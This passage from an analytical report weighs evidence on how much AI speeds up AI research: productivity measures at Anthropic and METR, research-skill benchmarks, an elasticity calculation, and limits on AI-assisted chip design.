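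| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code at Anthropic written by AI | From low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8×, 2024 to mid-2026 | More code is not necessarily more progress |
| Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes under only high-level supervision | From 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | The remaining work may be harder |
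| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff | About 4× | People may misjudge their own speed |
| Gain reported by technical workers in a METR survey | 1.4× to 2× | The same |

The apparent speedup in research depends heavily on the measure used. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, output would be only 1.35× its previous level. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if people spend much of the saved time on checking.

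Self-reported productivity gains from AI call for particular caution. In an experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, but no comparable experiment has confirmed a fourfold gain.

Results from tests of research skill are also mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of what to do next in a research project with those human researchers had made. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them, and so less compute. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%,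 which is small compared with the yearly gains from algorithms.

Tasks that AI can't do may also limit overall progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of improvement that could help. More efficient AI uses the same compute to do more of the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. If the tasks left to people are essential, efficiency gains alone have diminishing returns. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop progress.

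We can infer little about the elasticity of substitution from this evidence. If AI made research labour four times as productive and compute stayed fixed, the formula above gives 1.6 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5, 2 times at 1, and 2.25 times at 2. METR's interval for the recent acceleration at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, contains all three values. Laboratories could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest but expect to be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

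### AI-assisted chip design

AI might also help end a hardware slowdown by improving chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes AI improving chip technology from AI and robots building more chips. Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps design chips.

Better design can improve chip performance substantially. More than half of Rubin's gain over Blackwell in low-precision arithmetic, measured on a log scale, came from something other than extra transistors. AI systems that could search through many more designs might find further gains of this kind.

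Faster design would not speed up the other steps. Suppose a new generation of chips takes two years, one of them spent on design, and improves price-performance 1.7×. If AI halved the design time, a generation would take 18 months, and the yearly gain would rise from 1.3× to about 1.4×. Even that assumes factories and memory makers could have their own improvements ready six months sooner.

Dettmers's view that memory could not keep a much faster chip supplied with data makes this assumption doubtful. If he is right, faster design would achieve little unless the development of memory and manufacturing also sped up. AI could help with this too, but engineers would still have to build equipment, make test chips and wait for the results. Chan and colleagues also expect hardware to respond more slowly than software, because a laboratory can use a better model for research almost immediately,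 whereas better hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction that take years.
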